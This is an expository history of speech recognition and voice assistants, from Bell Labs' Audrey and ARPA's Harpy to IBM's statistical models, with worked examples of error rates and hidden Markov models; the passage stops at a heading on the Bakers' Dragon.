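# Personal assistant agents from Audrey and DragonDictate to Siri, Alexa and ChatGPT: a history of what was promised and what worked

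## What a personal assistant does and how its performance is measured

A personal assistant agent is software that interprets one person's requests in ordinary language and acts on them, using access to that person's devices, data or accounts. The best-known examples are Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant, and since 2022 programs built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, have begun to do the same work. Access matters as much as language, because without it a program could explain how to cancel a dentist's appointment but could not cancel it. *Personal LLM Agents* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes assistants that can read a user's data and sensors, control the user's devices and reach services behind private accounts.

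A dictation program does less than an assistant. It turns speech into text, and the user decides what to do with the text. Both rely on a speech recogniser, so their histories overlap for decades. A chatbot that only talks produces replies but changes nothing outside the conversation. *Like Having a Really bad PA* (Luger and Sellen, 2016), an interview study of people who used Siri and its rivals, distinguishes agents that carry out tasks from chatbots that mimic conversation. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) similarly separates task-completion systems from chitchat systems. One product can do both. Siri also tells jokes, and a language model that mostly chats becomes part of an assistant once it can make tool calls, which are structured requests for another program to do something.

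### One request, step by step

In the classic design, a spoken request to a smart speaker, such as "set a timer for fifteen minutes", passes through a chain of separate components. Most of this history concerns attempts to improve individual components.

The device first has to detect that someone is addressing it, so it listens continuously for a wake word such as "Alexa". It then records what follows and commonly sends the recording to a cloud service, as *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (2023) describes. Some designs keep everything on the device. Coucke, Saade and colleagues (2018) built one, described in *Snips Voice Platform*, that ran on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card.

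The speech recogniser then turns the recording into text. In the Snips design, an acoustic model converts sound into probabilities of speech sounds, and a language model, which assigns probabilities to sequences of words, picks a likely sentence. The language model helps the recogniser handle a good deal of mumbled speech. It is little help in telling "fifteen" from "fifty", because "set a timer for fifteen minutes" and "set a timer for fifty minutes" are equally ordinary requests.

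The next component extracts an intent, the action the request asks for, and its slots, the details needed to carry it out. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026), describes two ways to do this. The simplest systems use handwritten rules, such as one that triggers the alarm intent for any sentence containing "wake me", "set an alarm" or "get me up". Most systems instead use a model trained on labelled examples. The model tags each word as the beginning of a slot, the continuation of one, or neither, and assigns an intent to the whole sentence. The program then converts the slot's words into a standard form, such as "San Francisco" into the airport code SFO or "fifteen" into 15. *Timers and Such* (Lugosch, Papreja and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of recorded commands labelled in this style. In its scheme, the kitchen request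 becomes the intent SetTimer with a slot for the minutes, whether the speaker says "set timer for" or "start timer for".

The dialogue manager checks whether every required slot has a value. If the user had said only "set a timer", it would ask for how long. It also has to decide how far to trust the transcript. Recognisers often compute a confidence score, and Jurafsky and Martin describe a policy with three thresholds for it. If the score is below the lowest threshold, the system says it did not understand. Between the lowest and the middle, it asks outright whether it heard correctly. Between the middle and the highest, it repeats the detail in passing, and above the highest it acts without confirming. Asking outright makes mistakes easy to correct, but it is slow and awkward, especially for a small request like an egg timer.

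The assistant then starts the timer using a template, which is a request pattern that a developer has linked to a fixed sequence of actions. The last components generate a reply, "Fifteen minutes, starting now," and convert it to speech.

The chain is still in use. *Talk to Me, Jarvis* (2026) presents a voice assistant for autonomous racecars that follows the old order of wake-word detection, speech recognition, command selection and spoken reply, but uses a language model to select from a list of predefined commands. Cloud models selected commands well without special training, but the network added delay. Smaller models trained for the task and run locally gave the best balance of speed and accuracy.

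A chain is weak because each component treats the previous one's output as correct. In *Towards an ASR error robust Spoken Language Understanding System*, Ruan, Nechaev and colleagues in Amazon's Alexa group report that recogniser errors significantly degrade the intent and slot results downstream. Lugosch and colleagues built two alternatives. One trains the understanding component on the recogniser's faulty transcripts, so that its training data includes the kinds of mistakes it will receive in use. The other drops the transcript and maps sound directly to intent and slots.

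### Word error rate and task success rate

The standard measure of a speech recogniser covers only that one link. An evaluator lines up the recogniser's output with a transcript of what the speaker actually said, finds the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other, and divides:

word error rate = 100 × (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / words actually spoken

Inserted words count, so the rate can exceed 100%. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, another chapter of the same textbook, work through a 13-word snatch of telephone talk with six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, which comes to 76.9%. They also collect rough error rates for leading systems on recordings of American English, as researchers reported them around 2023 and 2024:

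| Recordings | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clean recordings | 1.4% |
| Telephone conversations between strangers | 5.8% |
| Telephone conversations within families | 11% |
| Interviews with speakers of African American English | 16.2% |
| Dinner parties, distant microphones | 25.5% |

An error rate means very little without the recording conditions. People tend to speak more slowly and clearly to machines than to each other, so commands to an assistant are among the easier kinds of speech to recognize. Placing the microphone on the far side of a noisy kitchen reduces that advantage.

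Word error rate has a second problem: it counts every error equally, whether or not the error changes what the assistant does. If a user says "set a timer for fifteen minutes" and the recogniser returns "set a timer for fifty minutes", it has made one error in six words, a rate of 17%, and the timer goes off 35 minutes late. If it returns "set timer for fifteen minute", it has dropped one word and altered another, a rate of 33%, but the timer still goes off on time.

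Boros, Eckert and colleagues (1996), in *Towards Understanding Spontaneous Speech*, noticed the same thing in a German train-timetable service. When the system recognized "I want to go to Berlin" as "I wonder go to Berlin", it got a third of the words wrong but still had the information it needed, whereas the single error of recognizing "Bonn" as "Berlin" gave it the wrong destination. But across 10,114 utterances recorded from the public, the share of meaning the system got right rose almost linearly with the share of words it got right, because errors affected important words and filler words about equally. Sanders, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also found that word error rate had linear effects on other measures of performance, in travel-planning sessions that paid users held with eight research groups' systems in 2000 and 2001.

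Wang, Acero and Chelba (2003), in *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy*, found that a system could get more words wrong and still understand requests better. They replaced a recogniser's language model, which had learned from air-travel questions which words tend to follow which, with one trained to find the intents and slots in such questions. On 469 test sentences the word error rate rose from 8.2% to 12.0%, while slot errors fell from 11.6% to 9.8% and wrong intents from 7.9% to 5.6%. The new model made mistakes in words that mattered little to the meaning, turning "a flight that flies from Memphis" into "a flight the flights from Memphis", whereas the old one had turned "Alaska airlines" into "last the airlines". With a more accurate recogniser the advantage on slots nearly vanished (9.0% against 8.8%), though the advantage on intents held up.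 Even on perfect transcripts the understanding component got 5.1% of slots wrong, errors that better speech recognition alone could not remove.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Boros and colleagues adjusted one setting on one recogniser and left the rest of the system alone, while Wang and colleagues changed what the recogniser was trained to get right. Word error rate is a fair guide to progress within a design but a poor one for comparing designs with different aims. It also can't be used to predict whether a particular timer will ring on time.

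Large language models have weakened the link between transcription errors and task performance a little further. Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, added echo and increasingly loud office noise to synthetic speech, transcribed it, and gave the transcripts to four language models. The models tolerated errors up to a point. When the researchers corrected one type of word at a time, correcting names usually helped most, and correcting verbs helped surprisingly little. However, the tasks included summarising long conversations, where a lost detail may well be repeated later, unlike in a six-word command.

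Users care about the task success rate, the share of requests that end in the result they wanted. An intermediate measure is the slot error rate, the share of details, such as a time or a room, that the system gets wrong. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a user requests an appointment with Chris at 10:30 in room Gates 104, and the system enters 11:30. Only one of the three slots is wrong, but that is enough to make the appointment wrong. Lugosch and colleagues count a command as correct only if every slot is correct, and they doubt that a cooking timer should get partial credit for a number that merely looks similar to the one requested.

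Even task success doesn't measure how much effort the user had to make. A timer that starts on the fourth attempt, or after three tedious questions, still counts as a success. *PARADISE*, a 1997 framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems, combines task success with measures of the dialogue's efficiency and quality, and also takes account of users' own satisfaction.

### How small errors add up

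A component can look nearly perfect in a test while the product built on it still frustrates people, because small error rates add up over many words or steps. If a speech recogniser gets each word right with probability 0.95, about 40% of ten-word sentences will contain at least one error (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Similarly, an assistant that completes each step of a task with 99% reliability will complete about 90% of ten-step tasks and about 37% of hundred-step tasks. To complete 99% of ten-step tasks, it needs 99.9% reliability at every step.

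Jurafsky and Martin note that errors on a word in running speech depend heavily on errors on its neighbours. The multiplication wrongly assumes that they are independent. Take a hundred ten-word sentences with fifty wrong words among them. If the errors fall at random, about sixty sentences are fully correct. If the errors are packed into as few sentences as possible, ninety-five are. Real errors cluster in particular sentences, noisy rooms and speakers. A product with an average word accuracy of 95% can therefore work very well for most people and hardly at all for someone whose accent is missing from the training recordings.

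For multi-step tasks, the assumption can be wrong in either direction. An assistant that notices a failed step and tries again will succeed more often than the formula predicts. One that picks the wrong date at step two of ten may carry out the other nine steps flawlessly and still book the hotel for the wrong night.

People who have just been misheard speak louder and more slowly and exaggerate their syllables, and speech recognisers make more errors on these corrections than on ordinary speech. If an assistant handles nine requests in ten on the first attempt, its success rate by the second will therefore be lower than the 99% expected if the attempts were independent.

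### Expectations

Users cannot see these percentages. Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who writes about design, described two gaps between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution is the distance between wanting something done and knowing how to get the machine to do it. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of telling what the machine has done. Voice assistants are prone to both because they have no menu to show what they can do and often no screen to show what they did. In the kitchen example, the spoken reply is the user's only chance to catch the error before fifty minutes pass. Luger and Sellen applied Norman's terms to interviews with 14 regular users, mostly British and mostly using Siri, in the winter of 2014 to 2015. Half said they did not know what their assistant could do, and all 14 wanted to see a complex task confirmed on a screen before they trusted it. Interviews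 with 14 volunteers cannot establish how common these problems were, but they do show how the gulfs appear in daily use.

Users get many of their expectations from the people who sell assistants, and those expectations also affect how the technology develops. In 2006, Mads Borup, Harro van Lente and colleagues set out the study of these effects as the sociology of expectations. On their account, a promise about a technology attracts money, staff and allies before the technology exists. Once investors and rivals have accepted the promise, the people who made it have to meet it, and a product that falls short counts as a failure even if it is better than anything before it. A pessimistic forecast can also affect development by steering money away.

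To judge a claim about an assistant, hopeful or dismissive, readers need to know who made it and whether they had something to sell or a budget to defend. They also need to know which tasks it covers, because a success rate for setting timers doesn't show how well an assistant books flights. The conditions matter too. Coucke and colleagues open their 2018 paper by saying that speech recognition had reached human level in English, but a few pages later they explain that the system in question combined several neural networks, each with hundreds of millions of parameters, and was unfit for small devices. Finally, readers need to know whether the feature was on sale or existed only in a laboratory or a demonstration. With the commercial recogniser, the better of Wang and colleagues' two slot-finding models took about 180 times as long as the speech itself, so a five-second request would have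 taken fifteen minutes to decode.

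## 1952 to 1976: recognising digits, then a thousand words

In 1952 three engineers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, described a machine that could recognise spoken digits. Its nickname was Audrey, short for automatic digit recognition. Time magazine called it an "electronic telephone girl" that took a spoken telephone number and flashed numbered lights to show the result.

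*Automatic Recognition of Spoken Digits* (Davis, Biddulph and Balashek, 1952) describes Audrey's circuit, which first split the speech into two bands, one below 900 cycles per second and one above. In each band it counted how often the electrical wave crossed zero. A wave crosses zero twice per cycle, so 1,000 crossings a second indicate a tone of about 500 cycles per second, and the count gave a simple estimate of the strongest frequency in the band. This works for speech because the vocal tract is a resonating tube, which concentrates the energy of a vowel at a few frequencies called formants. The counts from the two bands roughly tracked the first two formants. As a person speaks a digit, these two frequencies move, and a plot of one against the other traces a shape. Lindgren's 1965 survey, *Machine recognition of human language*, shows visibly different shapes for "three", "five" and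 "seven". Audrey held one standard pattern for each digit, compared the incoming pattern with all ten and picked the best match.

Davis and colleagues report 97 to 99% accuracy for telephone-quality digits from a single speaker, after the engineers had adjusted the circuit to that person's voice. Without the adjustment, according to Lindgren, accuracy fell to between 50 and 60%. Later accounts often repeat a different number. *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* (Spicer, 2021), a history from the Computer History Museum, gives 90%, and only when the inventor was speaking. The 1952 paper contradicts both claims, because it reports higher accuracy and the engineers could readjust the circuit for anyone. The 90% may have come from confusion with a 1958 successor, for which Lindgren reports that figure when speakers changed their voices to suit the machine.

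The difference matters for telephone numbers. If errors are independent, 98% accuracy per digit gets a whole seven-digit number right about 87% of the time, and 90% accuracy gets it right 48% of the time. At 55%, a typical result for a speaker the machine has not been adjusted for, the figure is less than 2%. Retuning a six-foot rack of electronics for each caller would have been impractical for a telephone company.

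Vocabularies grew slowly after that. IBM's Shoebox, which the engineer William Dersch demonstrated in the early 1960s, recognised 16 words: the ten digits and six arithmetic commands such as "plus" and "total". Another IBM machine, by Genung Clapper, recognised the words one to nine, one fewer than Audrey. In 1967 Science News described it as promising but a long way from a computer that could understand sentences.

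In 1960 J.C.R. Licklider, who soon afterwards took charge of computing research at the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), estimated that significant speech recognition would arrive by 1965, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. Lindgren, whose forecast proved more accurate, found no machine in 1965 that could handle continuous speech and did not expect one before the end of the decade.

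Researchers had assumed that they could quickly automate speech recognition once they found the acoustic signature of each speech sound, but these signatures change with the neighbouring sounds, the speaker and even the speaker's mood. In 1959 Peter Denes and D. B. Fry tried adding knowledge of the language, in the form of stored probabilities of one sound following another, such as a "t" after a "k". Their machine combined these probabilities with acoustic measurements. According to Lindgren, this did little to improve recognition of individual sounds but doubled the share of whole words the machine got right, in a test with only four vowels and nine consonants. The stored probabilities were a precursor of the language models in later recognisers.

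### Pierce's letter and McCarthy's reply

In 1969 John Pierce, a senior research manager at Bell Labs, attacked the whole field in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* titled "Whither Speech Recognition?". Funders had reason to pay attention, because Pierce had chaired the committee whose 1966 report led the US government to cut its support for machine translation.

Pierce thought speech recognition attracted money because it was glamorous. "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor," he wrote in the letter. He thought most of the people building recognisers behaved like "mad inventors" or untrustworthy engineers.

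Pierce's scientific argument was better. He argued that people follow speech largely by knowing what a conversation is about and guessing what the other person has said, without hearing each sound or word distinctly. He concluded that a general phonetic typewriter, which would type whatever anyone said, was impossible unless it had the intelligence and linguistic knowledge of a native speaker. He left open whether narrower uses might be profitable, but did not see a sound business in the 95% accuracy that researchers had reached with small vocabularies and few speakers.

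That November, John McCarthy, who directed artificial intelligence research at Stanford, drafted a point-by-point reply to the letter. He had a stake because ARPA was paying for speech research at Stanford, including the doctoral thesis of Vicens (1969), *Aspects of Speech Recognition by Computer*.

McCarthy declined to argue about glamour and deceit because Pierce had offered no evidence and made no exceptions. He also agreed that a program can fool some people some of the time without understanding anything. Pierce had raised this point as a warning about researchers who wanted machines to pass for human.

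Pierce had argued that keyboards, punched cards and screens already worked well, and compared talking to a computer to steering a car with reins. McCarthy answered that most people talk four to ten times as fast as they type, though keyboards remained standard for decades. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975) contains some evidence for McCarthy's side. Bill Woods, of the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), told the meeting about an experiment in which pairs of people solved problems together over various channels. Every combination of channels that included voice was faster than every combination without it. But both partners were human, so the experiment did not include the delays that occur when a computer misrecognises speech and the user has to repeat it.

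On the native speaker, McCarthy gave a good deal of ground. The draft agrees that typing out ordinary speech often requires understanding, then lists four reasons to carry on:

- Nobody yet knew how much English a machine could transcribe from sound and grammar alone.
- A phonetic transcript of what someone actually said might be useful to people or to other programs, even without standard spelling.
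- When a person talks directly to a computer, the program can use the same limits on what makes sense that a human listener would.
- Research on meaning was moving even more slowly than research on speech, but the two could join up later.

In 1972 Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Hearsay-I, one of the first systems to recognise connected speech, which has no pauses between words. One of its tasks was recognising spoken chess moves, where it used the position on the board to rule out interpretations that made no sense. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy gives a word error rate of 7% for chess, against an average of 45% over a wide range of tasks. Some of that gap is due to careful training for chess rather than the use of the board position.

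Pierce's first reason took longer to test, and the result weakened his case more. Dictation programs eventually transcribed general English using statistics about which words follow which, without anything like a native speaker's understanding. Pierce was right that a recogniser has to guess from context, but he overestimated how much intelligence the guessing takes.

McCarthy defended the "mad inventors" by saying that most were learning something about speech and about writing programs that work in very complex circumstances. His defence held up well, as methods from the 1970s speech projects later spread to other kinds of software. In the draft, he conceded Pierce's complaint that experimental results were often obscure, and admitted that computer science had no settled idea of a good experiment, which caused ARPA real trouble a few years later.

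McCarthy answered Pierce's 95% figure by writing in the draft that programs on a PDP-10, a large computer of the day, could recognise 100 words in real time with 95% accuracy, which he said was not good enough. He thought speech might become economically useful in limited settings, such as giving commands to a shared computer, if there were a machine ten times as fast, a display of the words the computer had recognised, and a few years of better programming. This was roughly right for isolated words. A 1975 Bell Labs paper, *A Speaker-Independent Digit-Recognition System*, reports about 92% accuracy for the best systems on 561 isolated words from a speaker they had been trained on, and close to perfect accuracy on digits. It describes success with continuous speech as only moderate. By then several military and civil agencies were building or testing isolated-word recognisers.

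The draft accepts Pierce's closing questions for researchers as reasonable. It ends by accusing him of really aiming the letter at research funders, and of having already ended speech recognition work at Bell Labs. *On the Recognition of Isolated Digits From a Large Telephone Customer Population* (1983), a later paper from the laboratory, dates its recognition research back "close to a decade". That leaves out Audrey and is consistent with a long interruption.

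### ARPA's thousand words

The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that Lawrence Roberts, who then ran ARPA's computing office, started the Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee under Pierce. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker. According to Woods, the experts ARPA consulted understood that the system also had to work in real time, with background noise, and be ready within three years. They said no and proposed a less ambitious system in five years.

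Their list of goals was unusually specific for artificial intelligence research, and included the remark that the system should be demonstrable in 1976 "with a moderate chance of success". Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, reproduce the list and compare it with the final systems. The most successful was Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon:

| | Goal set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
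|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Many, cooperative, General American dialect | Three men and two women |
| Conditions | Quiet room, good microphone | Computer terminal room, close-talking microphone |
| Adjustment to each speaker | Slight | 20 training sentences |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Semantic error | Under 10% | 5% |
| Computing per second of speech | About 300 million instructions | 28 million instructions |

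Semantic error is the share of sentences that lead to the wrong action. Erman and colleagues count a sentence as correct if the system produces the same database query as it would from a perfect transcript, even if some words are wrong. The measure is therefore closer to a task success rate than to a word error rate, and it was a sensible choice in 1971.

Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund five more. The main contractors were Carnegie Mellon, BBN, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), System Development Corporation (SDC) and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They shared much of Pierce's diagnosis. Woods described an early experiment in which people tried to read speech sounds off spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in a recording. They got about 25% of the sounds wrong, even when they could name several candidates. When they could also search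 the vocabulary by computer and use their sense of which words went together, they identified 96% of the words, and nearly all their remaining mistakes were confusing "a" with "the". Pierce had concluded from similar observations that machines would need the knowledge people have, and ARPA's contractors restricted the subject and the grammar to reduce how much of it a machine needed.

### How Harpy worked

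Harpy took this approach to its limit. Its designers put all the system's information about permitted sentences into a single network before anyone spoke to it. Bruce Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, grew out of a comparison of Hearsay-I with Dragon, James Baker's research system at the same university, which searched every path through such a network.

Erman and colleagues explain the construction with a toy grammar that allows six sentences: "please help me", "please help us", and "please show" followed by "me" or "us" and then "everything" or "something". A program converts the grammar into a network of words, in which every route from start to finish is a permitted sentence. It then replaces each word with a small network of its possible pronunciations. Finally, it applies rules for the places where words meet, because people run the end of one word into the beginning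 of the next. For the full vocabulary of 1,011 words, the network had 15,000 nodes, each standing for a short piece of sound, and took 13 hours to compile on a PDP-10.

Recognition is then a search for the route that best fits the recording. Harpy cut the speech into short segments and worked through them in order. At each segment it extended every remaining route to the next possible nodes, scored how well each node matched the sound, and added that score to the route's total. If two routes reached the same node, it kept the better one. It then dropped every route whose total was too far behind the best one. This method is called beam search, and the largest gap allowed is the beam width.

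Suppose the user of the toy system says "please show us something". After "please", one route leads into "show" and another into "help". If "show" has 90 points, "help" has 84 and the beam is 10 points wide, the search keeps both. If the next vowel takes them to 97 and 85, "help" drops out, which rules out two of the six sentences. A system that chose one route after the first consonant might have chosen wrongly, while one that followed every route to the end would have wasted most of its time. The search slows down when several routes score about the same, because the beam keeps many of them, and runs quickly when one is clearly ahead. Harpy usually had to match only about 3% of the nodes. However, the search can discard the correct route early and never recover it, and the designers could set the beam's width only by trial and error.

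Harpy reached a word error rate of 3% and a semantic error of 5% on a 1,011-word task, searching a collection of documents on artificial intelligence. Much of this accuracy came from its restrictive grammar, which allowed an average of 33 words at each point in a sentence, so the system never had to choose from the full thousand. BBN's travel-planning system, HWIM, allowed an average of 196 words and misinterpreted 56% of its test sentences. SDC's system allowed 105 and misinterpreted 76%. These systems had different tasks and speakers, and none was fully debugged, so grammar can't explain the whole difference.

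A small experiment with Hearsay-II, Carnegie Mellon's other entry, better separates the effects of vocabulary size and grammar. With a tight grammar, increasing the vocabulary from 250 words to 1,011 raised semantic error from 5.9% to 11.8%. Loosening the grammar while keeping the 250 words raised it from 5.9% to 20.6%. The test had only 34 sentences, so these rates represent two, four and seven mistakes, but they suggest that reaching a thousand words was easier than handling a looser grammar.

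Hearsay-II was the more ambitious design. Separate programs for units such as syllables, words and phrases posted their guesses in a shared store called a blackboard, where other programs could extend or revise them. In one example, a user asks "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" and the system turns the question into an instruction to narrow a list of papers to those two authors. This instruction is an intent with slots, in the terminology of later assistants. A further component displayed the answer and kept track of the conversation.

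Hearsay-II was less accurate than Harpy on the same task and, by Reddy's estimate, 2 to 20 times slower. Erman and colleagues report a 9% semantic error rate for Hearsay-II on 23 new sentences, or two errors, while Reddy gives 16% on about 100 sentences from the training data with the simple grammar and 26% with a more complex one. Erman and colleagues attribute Harpy's lead to its wider search, its better rules for word boundaries and far more debugging, which its speed had made easier. They also expected Harpy's single network to become awkward for tasks that needed more complicated kinds of knowledge.

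### Why no assistant followed

Reddy called the programme one of the few five-year predictions in artificial intelligence to come true "on time and within budget". He led the group that built the winning system, but the table of goals supports his claim. The goals described a laboratory demonstration, though, and several of their conditions would have been hard to meet outside a laboratory.

Harpy made more errors when it was not adjusted to the speaker. In a separate test on strings of digits, its word error rate was 2% with patterns adjusted to each speaker and 7% with one set of patterns for everyone, tried on 20 people, ten of whom were new to the system. Over a telephone, the rate rose to as much as 11%. Using the same calculation as for Audrey, Harpy would have recognised a whole seven-digit number correctly about 87%, 60% and 44% of the time at these three error rates. This was progress,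 because connected digits are harder to recognise than the separate ones Audrey handled, but at the highest telephone error rate an unfamiliar caller would still have reached a wrong number more often than not.

The contractors knew about the problem and had chosen to postpone it. At the 1975 workshop Bruno Beek, who managed speech research at the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center, divided speakers into "sheep", whom machines recognised very well, and everyone else. The sheep were usually speech researchers. Woods replied that the programme was "content to deal with sheep" for its five years. When Beek asked how many people "many speakers" meant, Reddy said between five and ten.

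Harpy's fixed network was another obstacle. It contained only permitted sentences, so Harpy could return nothing else, and a user who phrased a request differently would get the nearest match or nothing useful. Covering a new subject required writing a new grammar and compiling the network again. An assistant for the general public has to handle whatever people say, including their friends' names.

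Computing power also mattered, though perhaps less than it might seem. The goals were set for a machine that could execute 100 million instructions per second, and Reddy acknowledged that responses usually took longer than the speech. But one version of Harpy ran faster than real time on several tasks on an experimental multiprocessor, and another ran on a minicomputer with the full vocabulary.

ARPA then stopped funding the programme, and the usual explanation is a dispute over the tests. The National Research Council reports that ARPA had not worked out the details of testing at the start, that some of its managers believed the programme had missed its objectives, and that the agency did not fund the second five years. The 1975 minutes confirm that the details of testing had not been settled. When Beek asked for a test plan a year before the deadline, Reddy said that they had discussed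 one but that nothing had come of it. The contractors had also planned a second, shared task so that outsiders could compare the systems directly, but they dropped it because of a 20% budget cut.

But the same minutes show that money was running short well before there were any final results. In November 1975, ten months before Harpy's first demonstration, the programme's manager, Major Carlstrom, told the contractors that funding was reaching "a very strained point". The 1977 budget was already set, and he did not expect ARPA to return to its earlier level of support that year, though 1978 might be better. The later dispute over the tests may have helped end the programme, but it can't have caused the shortage.

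The military customers were also unimpressed. Beek complained that managers like him had "not gotten one thing" out of the programme that they could use. Woods said the long list of goals had left too few resources for the small applications that might have satisfied them. Carlstrom recalled that some of his superiors, on hearing about speech understanding, had said the Post Office had been doing it for years. They had seen machines that recognised single words and did not understand what else there was to pay for.

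Licklider, who again ran ARPA's computing office in the programme's later years, said in a 1988 interview that the programme had met its main objectives but never produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". ARPA did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984, and this time its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance.

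## 1972 to 2001: statistical recognition and dictation software

While most of ARPA's contractors wrote grammars and pronunciation rules by hand, two small groups treated speech recognition as a problem in probability and had computers estimate the probabilities from recordings and text. Frederick Jelinek led one group at IBM. The other was James and Janet Baker, a married couple who were then graduate students at Carnegie Mellon.

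Jelinek recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) that IBM became interested in speech recognition because it worried that computers would soon be fast enough for everybody and its business would dry up. Somebody suggested that speech recognition would need a great deal of computing. IBM started a research group in early 1972, and Jelinek, a Cornell professor who had phoned to ask for a summer job, was running it by the end of the summer.

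His field was information theory, which studies how to recover a message from a noisy channel such as a crackling telephone line. He and his colleague Lalit Bahl, who had also written a doctoral thesis in the subject, treated speech recognition as the same problem. A speaker has a sequence of words in mind, the voice and microphone turn it into a signal, and the recogniser has to find the words that most probably produced that signal.

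### Choosing the most probable words

The rule that follows from this is short:

best transcript = the word sequence with the largest P(sound given words) × P(words)

The first factor, from the acoustic model, is the probability that someone who meant to say these words would produce this sound. The second, from the language model, is the probability that anyone would say these words at all. IBM's group coined both terms. The recogniser has to compare candidates by the probability of the words given the sound. By Bayes' rule, that probability equals the product of these two factors divided by the probability of the sound. The divisor is the same for every candidate, so leaving it out doesn't change which one ranks highest.

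Suppose someone mumbles a request and two transcripts are in the running. These numbers are invented:

| Candidate | P(sound given words) | P(words) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "send a letter to my lawyer" | 2 in 1,000 | 50 in a billion | 100 in a trillion |
| "send a ladder to my lawyer" | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 3 in a trillion |

The sound fits "ladder" slightly better, but people ask for letters to lawyers far more often, so "letter" is about 33 times more likely. The same calculation makes unusual requests harder to recognize. A customer who does want to send a ladder has to pronounce it so clearly that the sound fits "ladder" more than 50 times better than "letter".

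### Hidden Markov models

To calculate P(sound given words), IBM's program cut the recording into slices of a hundredth of a second and labelled each slice with whichever of 200 typical sounds it most resembled. Each word had a hidden Markov model, a chain of states that roughly follows the sounds in the word. At every slice, the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next one, and it produces a label. Each of these events has a probability. The states are "hidden" because the recogniser receives only the labels, not the states that produced them. The model can handle slow speech by staying in a state for longer.

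Take an invented model of the word "no", with one state for the "n" and one for the "o". The "n" state produces a label called *hum* 80% of the time and *round* 20% of the time. The "o" state produces them 10% and 90% of the time. Staying and moving on are equally likely. If a recording gives *hum, hum, round*, there are two ways to get from "n" to "o":

- The "n" lasts two slices: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.144
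- The "o" lasts two slices: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.018

Together they give P(sound given "no") = 0.162. The recogniser calculates this probability for every rival word too. With hundreds of slices there are far too many routes to list, so IBM used a version of the Viterbi algorithm, which keeps only the most probable route into each state at each slice.

A training program estimates the probabilities from recordings with transcripts, so no expert has to set them. It starts with rough guesses and uses them to estimate which state produced each slice of a recording. It then recalculates the probabilities from those estimates and repeats the process until they settle. Engineers could also use this method to handle the way a speech sound changes with its neighbours, which was why the search for fixed acoustic signatures had failed. IBM's group made separate models of each sound for different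 neighbours on either side. With about 50 sounds, covering every combination would have required 125,000 models, too many to estimate, so a program grouped neighbours that had similar effects.

### Trigrams

P(words) was harder to estimate. IBM's early experiments avoided the problem with an artificial grammar that generated sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol". The researchers knew the exact probabilities of these sentences because they had set them. Around 1978 the group moved on to real office correspondence, for which nobody had a grammar. Stan Petrick, a linguist on loan to the group, had said "I will just make a little grammar", but according to Jelinek he never did. The group instead counted words, at the suggestion of John Cocke, an IBM computer designer.

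A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it. If "send a" occurs 400 times in a collection of text and "letter" follows it 60 times, the estimated probability of "letter" after "send a" is 60/400, or 15%. (These counts are invented too.) A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows eight trillion trigrams, and most of the sensible ones will never appear in any given collection. If "send a ladder" doesn't appear, its estimated probability is zero and the recogniser can never return it, however clearly the user speaks.

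IBM's remedy was to mix in shorter contexts:

P(ladder after "send a") = 0.6 × (share after "send a") + 0.3 × (share after "a") + 0.1 × (share of all words)

The weights must add up to one, and the group had a method for choosing the best ones. If "ladder" makes up 1 in 10,000 of the words after "a" and 1 in 100,000 of all words, the mixture gives it a probability of about 3 in 100,000, even though the trigram never occurred. The recognizer can still choose "ladder" at that probability if the speaker pronounces it clearly.

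Many experts thought this was hopeless as an account of language. Linguists knew that no simple chain of states could describe English, and artificial intelligence researchers doubted that it could replace knowledge of grammar and meaning. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, answer that the method needed only an approximation good enough to rank the candidates and never assumed that language was such a chain. The linguist Mark Liberman, in *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics* (2010), recalls that Jelinek's own favourite word for these models was "moronic", which Liberman took as a sincere challenge to do better.

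Jelinek is now best known for joking that his recogniser improved whenever he fired a linguist, but the wording is doubtful. According to Wikiquote's *Fred Jelinek* page, the context is unknown, and Jurafsky and Martin give his own recollection as "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up". That version, which doesn't mention firing, better fits his 2009 account that IBM's management lent the group three linguists, who went back to their old department. He didn't give up on grammar. In 1987 his group paid the University of Lancaster to mark up the grammatical structure of a large collection of English sentences, because he was "sure" that a grammatical model would beat trigrams. In 2004 he gave a talk called "Some of My Best Friends Are Linguists".

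### The Bakers' Dragon

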